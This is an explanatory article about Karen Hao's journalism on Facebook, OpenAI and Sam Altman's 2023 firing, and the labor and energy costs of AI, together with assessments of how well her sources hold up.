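# Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI, belief in AGI and the "empire of AI"

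## Who Karen Hao is and what she reported before the book

Karen Hao is an American journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since 2018. Her best-known work is *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She argues in it that OpenAI and its rivals gather resources, labor and knowledge much as colonial empires did. The book became a bestseller in the United States and abroad. Hao's page for the book lists five prizes, including the National Book Critics Circle Award, the Los Angeles Times's book award and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism.

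Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company beneath it, which could take investors' money but limited their returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first investors). OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a stake of about a quarter.

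OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, which is part of Hao's complaint. OpenAI's charter, for instance, counts only economically valuable work. Many of the people who worry about AGI came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement has funded much of the research on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

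### From engineering to journalism

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT in 2015 and went to work at the first startup to spin out of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. In WiDS Worldwide's *Covering AI and ethics washing in the tech industry with Karen Hao* (2021), she recounted that she had thought technology was the best way to achieve social change but found no incentives for it inside the industry. After working as a reporter and data scientist at the business site Quartz, she joined MIT Technology Review in 2018. She stayed until 2022, became its senior editor for AI, wrote its newsletter The Algorithm and co-produced the podcast In Machines We Trust.

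The Wall Street Journal then sent her to Hong Kong to cover Chinese technology and society. The *Selected Writing* list on Hao's website includes a 2022 story from that period about Chinese scientists leaving American universities as tensions between the US and China grew. She left the Journal in 2023, wrote for The Atlantic until 2024 and now freelances. She also co-created the AI Spotlight Series at the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism. The program has trained thousands of reporters around the world to cover AI.

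### An algorithm that cannot be fair in two ways at once

Much of Hao's early work at MIT Technology Review concerned software that helps decide what happens to people. In October 2019, for example, she and Jonathan Stray published an interactive article there, "Can you make AI fairer than a judge?", about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested while awaiting trial. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 means roughly a 10% chance of rearrest, 2 means 20%, and so on. Because a judge must either detain or release a defendant, someone has to choose the score at which "high risk" begins. The article lets readers choose it by moving a threshold across dots that represent 500 real defendants. Hao and Stray drew the sample from more than 7,200 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

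Every threshold produces mistakes. At the default one, 16% of the black defendants who were never rearrested would have gone to jail needlessly, compared with 7% of the white ones, even though COMPAS does not use race. The news organization ProPublica reported this disparity in 2016. Hao and Stray ask the reader to remove it. One way is to detain white defendants who score 7 or higher and black defendants who score 9 or higher, which brings the rate of needless detention to about 9% for both groups. But then a white defendant with a score of 7 goes to jail and a black defendant with the same score goes home, although they have the same estimated chance of rearrest.

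The reader has encountered two reasonable definitions of fairness: equal error rates for each group, and equal treatment for equal scores. No threshold satisfies both, because the groups' rearrest rates differ. In the Broward data, 52% of black defendants were rearrested and 39% of white ones. Suppose a score means the same thing for both groups, so that about three in ten people with a 7 will not be rearrested. The group with more rearrests will have more people above the threshold, and so more people above it by mistake. It also has fewer people who were never rearrested (48% against 61%), so the mistakes affect a larger share of those people. Better data would reduce the errors for both groups, but the conflict would go away only if the predictions became perfect or the two groups' rearrest rates became equal.

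Hao and Stray point out that those rates partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. They also object that COMPAS is less accountable than human judges, who make the same trade-offs. People can contest a judge's decision, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret.

In those years Hao also wrote about a survey of more than a hundred face datasets, which found that researchers had gradually stopped asking people for consent. She described how academics and civil rights groups spent two years pressing Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its face recognition service, to the police. She interviewed women whose faces strangers had put into pornographic deepfakes. For a piece on poverty, she followed lawyers who kept finding that automated scores had led to their clients losing benefits or being refused loans. She also reported on an experiment in which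 image-generating models, given a photo of a woman cropped at the neck, filled in a bikini or a low-cut top about half the time.

### Facebook's Responsible AI team

Hao became widely known for an investigation of Facebook that began with an invitation from the company. In the spring of 2020 Ari Entin, who handled communications for Facebook's AI work, asked whether she would like a closer look at it. She chose to follow Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through Facebook's advertising and news feed and by then led its Responsible AI team. After nine months of reporting, she published *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), which argued that Mark Zuckerberg's desire for growth had made the team irrelevant to the company's worst problems.

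Facebook's engineers train models to predict which posts a person will like, share or comment on, and then show those posts more prominently. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of the engineering staff were using a tool Quiñonero had built to train these models, and they had trained over a million with it. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, said on the record that a team tests each new model on a small group of users and discards it if engagement falls too far. Because people respond to outrageous posts, models that promote them tend to be kept, even if nobody involved wants outrage.

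Zuckerberg had published a chart of the same pattern in 2018, showing that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. His remedy was a second set of models to detect borderline posts and push them down the feed. Hao thought this tenuous because a detection model may need thousands or even millions of examples of a new falsehood before it can recognize it, and in the meantime the ranking models go on promoting it.

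Hao's evidence varied in strength. Some of it came from documents that The Wall Street Journal had already seen. In a 2016 presentation, Facebook researcher Monica Lee attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to the company's own recommendation tools. A task force later proposed ways to reduce polarization and conceded that some were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals did not move forward. Hao added accounts from former employees, many of them anonymous because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. One researcher told her that his team had found in "study after study" that models built to maximize engagement made users more polarized. He said the team had also proposed showing less depressing material to users who seemed depressed. A Facebook spokesperson could find no record of that proposal. Hao did not publish the polarization studies, so outsiders cannot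 check how the team separated the feed's effect from polarization that was happening anyway.

Quiñonero started Facebook's Responsible AI team in April 2018, after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The team had a broad mandate and little money. That August, President Trump promoted the hashtag #StopTheBias, accusing technology companies of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team began and wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate content. Bias became the team's priority, and its budget grew. In Hao's reading, the team worked on bias instead of misinformation because work on bias protected Facebook from Republican anger and coming regulation, while work on misinformation would have reduced engagement.

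In a podcast interview the next month, Earwolf's *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), Hao said that she had inferred part of this from the timing, and that Facebook had never confirmed that anti-conservative bias came up at the meeting. Facebook denied the motive and told her that it had built the team because it was the right thing to do.

Hao also reported a dispute at Facebook over competing definitions of fairness, the same problem raised by COMPAS. The Responsible AI team's written guidance said that if conservatives post more misinformation, a fair detector will flag more conservative posts, and likewise for liberals. Staff under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy and its most senior Republican, took fairness to mean that a detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that they blocked a medical-misinformation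 detector on these grounds after it had noticeably cut the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher said that retraining it to even out its effects would have left it with no impact on the problem. Kaplan's spokesperson denied any pattern of such interventions and would not discuss this kind of retraining on the record. The account of the detector comes from one person, though three national newspapers had separately reported that Kaplan's team or other policy executives weakened similar projects.

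Facebook's senior technologists attacked the article as soon as it appeared. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter of factual errors and "incorrect assumptions of ill intent", in posts that The Next Web (2021) collected. He also argued that polarization in the US began rising before Facebook existed, that it had fallen in many countries where people use Facebook just as much, and that cable news and talk radio were more likely causes. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, called the core narrative incorrect but, as VentureBeat noted, disputed none of the reported facts. Hao and her editor reviewed the alleged errors and found no mistakes. The article does carry two small amendments, one to a line suggesting that Kaplan had personally used the team's fairness software and one to clarify when a manager joined.

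LeCun's comparison between countries is a fair argument against blaming Facebook for American polarization as a whole, but it does not refute Hao's narrower finding. She obtained from Facebook a full list of its other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and confirmed that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Facebook replied that it spread such work across many teams.

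The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell defended the article, as did writers at The Next Web and VentureBeat. Two weeks after publication, Debbie Dingell, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, cited it while questioning Zuckerberg at a hearing. She asked whether the pattern in his 2018 chart still held, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem*.

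### The troll-farm report

In September 2021 Hao published the findings of an internal Facebook document. Jeff Allen, a data scientist who had since left the company, wrote it in October 2019, and someone else leaked it. Allen had counted the pages run by troll farms, groups that post provocative or false material in a coordinated way, in this case mostly from Kosovo and Macedonia. Troll farms ran all 15 of the most popular pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans, according to Sydney Business Insights. Their pages reached 140 million Americans a month. Three quarters of those people followed none of the pages and saw the posts because Facebook's system had put them in their feeds.

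In *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*, the computer scientist Menczer (2021) explained why such a system is easy to exploit. Troll farms copy posts that have already done well elsewhere. When few people have seen an item, its early likes are a poor measure of its quality, but a ranking algorithm amplifies them anyway, and a poor item that passes a certain level of popularity keeps spreading. Menczer's group had tested an algorithm that ranks items by a mix of quality and popularity, and found that giving weight to popularity was more likely to lower overall quality than raise it.

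The figure of 140 million is for the autumn of 2019, a year before the election, and counts everyone who was shown the content, regardless of how they reacted to it. In *How Deceptive Online Networks Reached Millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Facebook's data to study a different set of accounts, belonging to 49 networks that the company had identified between June 2020 and February 2021. They found that these networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook. Most people who saw material from the biggest networks saw it because ordinary users had reshared it. One network reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through reshares. This does not contradict Allen, but it gives users a larger role than Hao's emphasis on the algorithm would suggest. Appel and colleagues also found that the association between exposure to two of the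 networks and political beliefs largely disappeared once they adjusted for what the users were like beforehand.

### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, three months before the Facebook investigation came out. She left after managers told her to withdraw a research paper or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. According to WIRED (2021), she still did not know who had criticized the paper when she wrote a rebuttal to the criticisms.

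Hao obtained the unpublished draft within days and explained its contents to the public. Gebru had written it with the linguist Emily Bender and others, and it appeared in 2021 as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". It is a critical review of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT, and contains no new experiments. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit. It also argues that text scraped from the internet overrepresents the views of those who already dominate it, and that the resulting datasets are too big for anyone to audit. The title refers to the paper's claim that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that because the result is fluent,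 readers supply the meaning themselves and trust the text more than they should. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Hao also saw Gebru's departure as a matter of who gets to publish research, because the companies that employed many of the leading AI researchers could hold back findings that reflected badly on their products. Members of Congress cited her coverage of the departure as well as her Facebook stories, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile, *Karen Hao*.

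By then she had also published a profile of OpenAI, in February 2020. In 2022 she was the lead author of a series on "AI colonialism" that took her reporting well beyond Silicon Valley. "Empire of AI" traces what she reported in these stories to one cause, scaling, which means improving AI mainly with more data, more computing power and larger models. Only a handful of companies can afford it, and in Hao's account it explains their secrecy, their hold over research, and their demand for cheap labor, energy and water.

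## What people and documents inside OpenAI told her

Hao began reporting on OpenAI for MIT Technology Review by covering the staged release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce false news, so it published smaller versions first and the complete model only in November. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI never published it but let outsiders send it text and receive its replies, and that September it licensed the underlying model exclusively to Microsoft. In her story on the license, Hao recalled that OpenAI had raised its first money on a promise to work for humanity's benefit, free of commercial pressure.

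### The 2020 profile

Hao arrived at OpenAI's San Francisco office on August 7, 2019, for three days of interviews, a few weeks after Microsoft first invested $1 billion in the company. She told Pei (裴, 2026) in *AI公司需向善*, an interview in China Youth Daily, that researchers kept glancing at the head of communications to check whether they had broken the disclosure rules. She eventually spoke to nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts, and obtained some internal documents.

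*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opens with the staff's annual vote on when AGI would arrive. Half of them bet that it would come within 15 years. Hao's main finding was a "misalignment" between OpenAI's public principles and its private conduct. She thought that competition and a growing need for money had worn away its early commitment to openness.

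Her best example of the secrecy was a team called Foresight, which tested how far existing methods would improve with more data and computing power. The results persuaded OpenAI's leaders that scaling was the right strategy. They considered the results the company's main competitive advantage, so they kept them quiet for about six months and told employees and interns not to reveal them. OpenAI posted a paper on the work in January 2020 without its usual publicity. Hao also learned of a project to train one system on text, images and other data with enormous computing resources. OpenAI's leaders barred interns from the company meeting where they announced it.

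A spreadsheet showed that OpenAI tied salaries partly to how well employees had absorbed its charter, a 2018 document that committed the company to broadly shared benefits, safety and cooperation with other laboratories. Employees at level 3 of the technical ladder had to "understand and internalize" the charter, and those at level 7 had to hold colleagues accountable to it. Hao objected that OpenAI was departing from the charter's spirit while asking its staff to profess belief in it.

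Most of her sources insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. But her accounts of the spreadsheet and the late publication of the scaling results do not depend on anyone's memory.

"Empire of AI" reports that Altman wrote to employees that the profile was "clearly bad" though not catastrophic, and that it was fair to point out a gap between how people saw OpenAI and how it worked. He proposed adjusting the company's messaging. He was most bothered that someone had leaked documents, and OpenAI began investigating who had done it. The company did not speak to Hao again for three years.

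Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, responded by calling for regulation and more transparency. According to Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism*, he also tweeted that his confidence in Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high". The profile caused some unease among effective altruists, since many of them had friends at OpenAI or had supported it. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a member of their online forum asked for a reply because the profile had "painted a rather shady image" of the lab.

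### Why the board fired Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two days after the firing, The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which Hao and Charlie Warzel based on interviews with ten current and former employees.

Hao and Warzel traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was preparing a chatbot, and they quickly released their own as a modest research preview. Employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up in five days.

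Each side of the company then saw its own beliefs confirmed. The commercial staff had proof of an enormous market and wanted to launch more products. The staff who worried about existential risk saw 100 million people using a system in ways nobody had planned, some of them abusive, and wanted to slow down. Managers moved people from an already small trust-and-safety team to work on new kinds of abuse. Researchers who worked on controlling the models thought OpenAI had released GPT-4 too quickly. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, sided with the product builders, while Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, increasingly sided with the staff who worried about existential risk.

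The Atlantic called the dismissal "the culmination of a power struggle" between these two extremes. *A tale of two camps*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted that passage next to the board's statement. The programmer Willison (2023) thought the Atlantic article strongly supported the theory that the board had acted over safety and the speed of commercialization. But when Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, asked Hao three days after publication whether anyone knew why the board had fired Altman, she answered that they had "absolutely no idea". She did not know whether Sutskever had started the affair or merely delivered the news.

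The ten employees could describe the tension in the company, but they had not taken part in the board's decision to remove Altman. The people who had taken part later put more emphasis on their distrust of him. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. After years of such behavior, she said, none of the four could believe what he told them, according to Fortune (2024).

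"Empire of AI" largely agrees with Toner. Hao reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review panel, had approved it. Altman spent a full day with OpenAI's directors without mentioning this, and one of them later learned of it from an employee. In 2023 he told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the panel. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who oversaw the lawyers, and Kwon did not know where Altman had got that impression. Hao also says that Altman falsely told Sutskever that the director Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

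OpenAI's own inquiry contradicted the Atlantic's first explanation more strongly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary that attributed it to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary warrants caution because OpenAI never released the full findings, and the two new directors who oversaw the inquiry had joined the board after close consultation with Altman. Several of the incidents that destroyed the directors' trust also involved safety reviews. The split that Hao and Warzel described probably made Altman's evasions matter more to the people who caught them, but it was not why the board dismissed him.

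### OpenAI's history in the book

The book places this crisis in a longer history that begins with OpenAI's founding. The founders said they were creating a nonprofit so that no profit-seeking giant would control AGI. They had in mind Google, which had bought the leading laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014. In Hao's account, Altman won over Musk partly by adopting his language about the danger of AI. She told Big Think that OpenAI came out of both concern for civilization and a desire to beat its competitors.

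Sutskever supplied the technical strategy. He believed that fairly simple neural networks would become intelligent if they were large enough. By 2017 he and Brockman saw that the computing power behind leading results was doubling every few months, and that a nonprofit funded by donations could not keep up. Hao argues that Altman brought a business doctrine that suited this strategy well. He had adopted the investor Peter Thiel's idea that a company should aim for monopoly by being ten times better than the competition, and scaling offered a way to do that. The founders then fell out over who would control a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it, Brockman and Sutskever wavered between him and Altman, and Musk left after losing.

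Hao describes three groups inside OpenAI. One did exploratory research, another worked on safety and a third behaved like a startup. The groups were not clearly divided over speed. Dario Amodei led the people most worried about catastrophe, but he also led the work on GPT-3 and wanted to scale quickly so that a careful laboratory would be ahead when dangerous systems arrived. The safety group disagreed with Altman about how widely to release GPT-3 and how much he had promised Microsoft. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Hao thinks the two companies came to differ more in style than in substance, since Anthropic also raised billions of dollars to build ever larger models.

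By the middle of 2023 Sutskever believed that AGI was imminent and was spending half his time on safety, after years of working almost entirely on making models more capable. He was also losing faith in Altman, who he thought was slowing research down and making sound decisions about safety impossible. He told a group of new researchers that the core scientists would get into a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. One of those present described this to Hao, and two other people confirmed that he often mentioned the bunker. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the scene from an extract that The Atlantic ran in May 2025.

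Hao portrays Altman as a man who agrees with whoever is in front of him. Before the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, he told the safety staff that he shared their view and that the company should invest more in their research, but he told the product staff to keep going. One person who worked with him for several years told Hao that it felt like making progress, and that it became clear only over time that nothing had changed. Each group believed it had his support, and they felt deceived when they compared notes. Altman's own explanation is roughly that he avoids conflict, and a generous reader might agree.

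### Hao's sources, and Keach Hagey's

For the book, Hao conducted about 300 interviews with about 260 people, including about 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. The 260 also include people at other AI companies and people she met while reporting on the industry's effects abroad, although Big Think describes them all as employed by or close to OpenAI. She also had correspondence and internal documents. The book's dialogue often comes from the memories of people who were present.

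OpenAI and Altman declined to cooperate with Hao on her book. Shortly before its publication, Altman wrote on X that the company had taken part in only two forthcoming books, one by Keach Hagey about him and one by Ashlee Vance about OpenAI. He added that no book would get everything right, especially when some people were "so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying. He did not name Hao's book, and she replied that it was the one he had left out.

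Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, published "The Optimist" in May 2025, on the same day as "Empire of AI". She drew on more than 250 interviews, including many hours with Altman and conversations with his family and mentors. Her book is in places kinder to Altman than Hao's, but the two reporters agree almost entirely on the firing. Both say that Murati and Sutskever, rather than the outside directors, set it in motion by bringing complaints about Altman to the board. Transformer's *Book Review*, comparing the two books, notes that Hao confirms virtually everything in Hagey's account and often adds to it.

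Hagey found the same complaints earlier in Altman's career. At Loopt, his first company, senior staff told the board that he sometimes said things that were not true, and a dozen of them later called for his replacement. Transformer preferred Hagey's book because it was more focused, and thought Hao's polemics undermined her careful reporting. But it found Hao better on OpenAI's exit agreements, in which the company threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they criticized it. Altman said in 2024 that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. Unlike Hao, Hagey tends to give Altman the last word on the matter.

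The agreement between the books is impressive because one author had Altman's help and the other did not. Still, only a handful of people knew what the directors had discussed, and Hao and Hagey may well have interviewed the same ones. Some other sources that seem to confirm Hao's reporting only repeat it. For example, a report on OpenAI's leadership that Fortune (2025) covered took the claim that Murati did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" from Hao's Atlantic extract.

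### The trial and The New Yorker

A trial in 2026 provided better tests of Hao's account. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the nonprofit mission he helped to fund, and demanded $150 billion. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In a London interview a few days later, reposted by Prophecy Update (2026), Hao said she felt vindicated by the trial because the evidence matched what she had found. The defeat of Musk's legal claims does not make the documents less authentic.

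Emails and private notes about the founding, none of them written for a journalist, came out in the case. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Early in 2016 Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and Musk agreed. In his diary from late 2017, Brockman worried that the commitment to a nonprofit would prove to be a lie if they set up a for-profit company a few months later.

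These papers show that some of the founders never expected OpenAI to stay open. That corrects Hao's 2020 profile, which said competition had eroded an ideal of openness "over time". By August 2026 she had moved a long way in the other direction, telling Pei that the mission seemed to have been a cover from the start and that the stronger motive was to beat Google. The emails support this less clearly, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and also want to be the one who builds it. Altman's message combines fear of AI with rivalry in two sentences, and Sutskever argued for secrecy on the grounds that publishing the science could help someone careless build a dangerous system.

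Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their New Yorker investigation in April 2026, shortly before the trial. They had seen the memos on which the board acted and notes kept by Amodei. According to the investigation, as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), these documents together amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and like-minded colleagues had compiled some 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents at the other directors' request. One memo opens with a list of Altman's habits, the first of which is "Lying".

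Several of Hao's claims now have stronger support. Murati told The New Yorker on the record that everything she had shared with the board was accurate and that she stood by it. Farrow and Marantz also reported the unapproved release in India and Altman's silence about it. Hao had written that safety researchers were stunned by what Altman promised Microsoft in 2019, and Amodei's notes contain an example. OpenAI had pledged in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to AGI first. Amodei found a clause in the Microsoft contract that let the company block OpenAI from merging with such a project. He says Altman denied the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud.

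The same is true of a dispute about computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Hao reported Altman's assurance that Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had no worries about its resources. She set it beside Leike's public complaint, two days later, that the team had struggled to get them. Farrow and Marantz put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, often on the oldest machines.

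Other scenes are no better corroborated than they were in 2025. The bunker, the private assurances before DALL-E 2 and the executives' description of Altman's conduct as abuse all come from people Hao does not name. So does her account of the directors confronting him about the lie over McCauley, when he reportedly mumbled that he thought she could have said it. The New Yorker describes a similar call, on which Altman said he could not change his personality, but this too comes from unnamed participants, and he does not recall saying it. Sutskever's remark that Altman should not have his "finger on the button" appears in both accounts in nearly the same words. This suggests that someone remembered it well or wrote it down, but both accounts may rely on the same director.

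Even the memos are weaker evidence than they look. In a deposition for Musk's case in October 2025, Sutskever testified that much of his material had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. A genuine memo therefore proves that an accusation was made, but not that it was true. The accusations that have held up best are those, like the one about the release in India, where someone could compare what Altman said with what OpenAI had done. His reasons are harder to establish. Many of the colleagues who explained them to Hao had already lost faith in him, and he and OpenAI would not talk to her, so the book has few people to argue his side.

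## The empire comparison and the evidence on labor, energy and water

Hao compares AI companies to empires on four points. The first two are that empires "seized and extracted resources" belonging to other people and "exploited labor" from those they ruled to enrich themselves, in the book's words as quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. She argues that AI companies likewise take personal data, the work of writers and artists, land and water, and pay very little for the work of preparing data. Her third point is that AI companies can hold back inconvenient research, as Google tried to do with "Stochastic Parrots", much as empires controlled the production of knowledge. Finally, empires claimed to be civilizing the world and to be better than some wicked rival. OpenAI similarly promises AGI for everyone's benefit and has cast first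 Google and then China as the rival.

Scholars had made the comparison before Hao did. "The Costs of Connection" proposed the idea of "data colonialism". In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), her introduction to an MIT Technology Review series on AI colonialism, Hao described reading the book on her honeymoon in Spain. She conceded there that the AI industry does not seize land as the conquistadors did or rely on mass slavery, and that equating it with colonial violence would diminish past suffering. But she argued that the industry makes the powerful richer at the expense of communities that empires had already impoverished.

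The series covered South Africa, Venezuela, Indonesia and New Zealand. In South Africa, Hao and her colleagues reported on AI surveillance that they said was reviving racial hierarchies. In Indonesia, they met ride-hailing drivers who had organized against the algorithms that managed them. In New Zealand, they met a couple using AI to revive the Māori language.

### Data workers in Venezuela

*How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) is about data workers in Venezuela. Data workers label, filter or write the material on which companies train AI. Around 2017 carmakers began investing billions in self-driving cars, whose software learns from video in which people have marked every pedestrian, vehicle and trash can. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time, so many educated people with internet connections lacked an adequate income. By mid-2018 about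 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labeling platforms, where they made up three quarters of the workforce.

Oskarina Fuentes had trained as an oil and gas engineer. She moved to Colombia in 2019, fell ill with diabetes and began working full time from home for Appen, a platform that supplies Google and Facebook. At first she averaged $70 a week, about what she had earned at a call center. Then more people joined and tasks became scarce. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal, but an occasional task paid $300 in a few hours. She had only seconds to claim a task, so she stopped going for walks on weekdays and set an alarm that woke her at night when work appeared. Appen once suspended her account for "dishonest answers". It admitted this was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months to get the account back.

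Another company, Scale AI, recruited Venezuelans to its Remotasks platform with a program that promised training, bonuses and minimum hourly wages. It later stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week, cut the bonuses and, in April 2021, closed the program. Hao's co-reporter Andrea Paola Hernández opened an account in Venezuela to check what workers had told them, and earned 11 cents in two hours, including a tutorial. Scale said average pay in Venezuela was slightly more than 90 cents an hour. It also said it set pay by project, not by country, and that its records showed no outstanding payments from the program. Appen said it paid above the minimum wage.

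A beginner's 11 cents is not typical of what experienced workers earned. Fuentes made $200 to $300 a month in 2023, when Colombia's minimum wage was $209, according to an El País report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*. She told Hao, "I've survived because of this platform." Her case shows insecurity more clearly than low pay. The platforms could change rates, withhold tasks or close accounts at will, and workers had no effective way to object. When a group in North Africa tried to fight a pay cut, Scale threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests", according to screenshots the workers provided.

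### The Kenyans who filtered text for OpenAI

Hao's 2023 reporting from Kenya covered work that went directly into ChatGPT. TIME had published the story first, in January of that year. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described how OpenAI built a filter to recognize violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. The filter had to learn from labeled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an American outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. Perrigo saw payslips and contracts and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers. The workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

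Perrigo's four workers were anonymous. Hao found three who were willing to be named, and they appeared in a podcast that July, The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). Alex Kairu read about stabbings and suicides for eight hours a day. He had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him until he fell asleep. Mophat Okinyi read descriptions of child abuse and began to avoid his wife and the stepdaughter he doted on. One evening his wife asked him to bring home fish for dinner, and when he arrived with three pieces, she and the girl had moved out. He complained that Sama's counselors asked him how his day had been. He and another worker, Mathenge, made similar complaints in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*.

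Sama replied that its leaders had not known about the psychological effects, that it offered licensed therapists and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. OpenAI said it had not known how little of the fee reached the workers. The companies and the workers also disagree about workload and pay. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages per shift, while Sama said 70. The Journal's pay range, about $1.50 to $3.75 an hour, nearly matches what Sama had told Perrigo, and Sama would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. Perrigo's lower figures are probably closer to what most workers earned, because he had documents and the most junior workers made up most of the teams.

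Sama ended the work eight months early. According to Perrigo, it did so after OpenAI asked it to collect violent and sexual images, some of them illegal in the United States. The workers later helped form a union and petitioned Kenya's parliament for better protection. Hao pointed out that because OpenAI had built its safeguards mainly for English, people who used ChatGPT in Swahili were more likely to see the kind of text that Kairu and his colleagues had spent months filtering out.

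### "Five cars"

Hao's best-known figure on energy appeared in her June 2019 article for MIT Technology Review (2019), whose headline compared the emissions from training a single AI model to the lifetime emissions of five cars. The estimate came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models for up to a day, measured the power the processors drew, and multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported. They then added 58% for cooling and other overheads and calculated the carbon dioxide emitted, using the US average for emissions per unit of electricity.

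By this method, training a large Transformer (the design behind most later language models) emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. The headline's figure of 626,155 pounds, compared with 126,000 for a car and its fuel, was for neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs to find a better one. Hao's article evidently said so, since *AI training pollutes a lot more than previously thought* (De Maesschalck, 2019) included this condition in a summary the next day. But someone who read only the headline would have thought the figure described an ordinary training run, which emitted about 3,000 times less.

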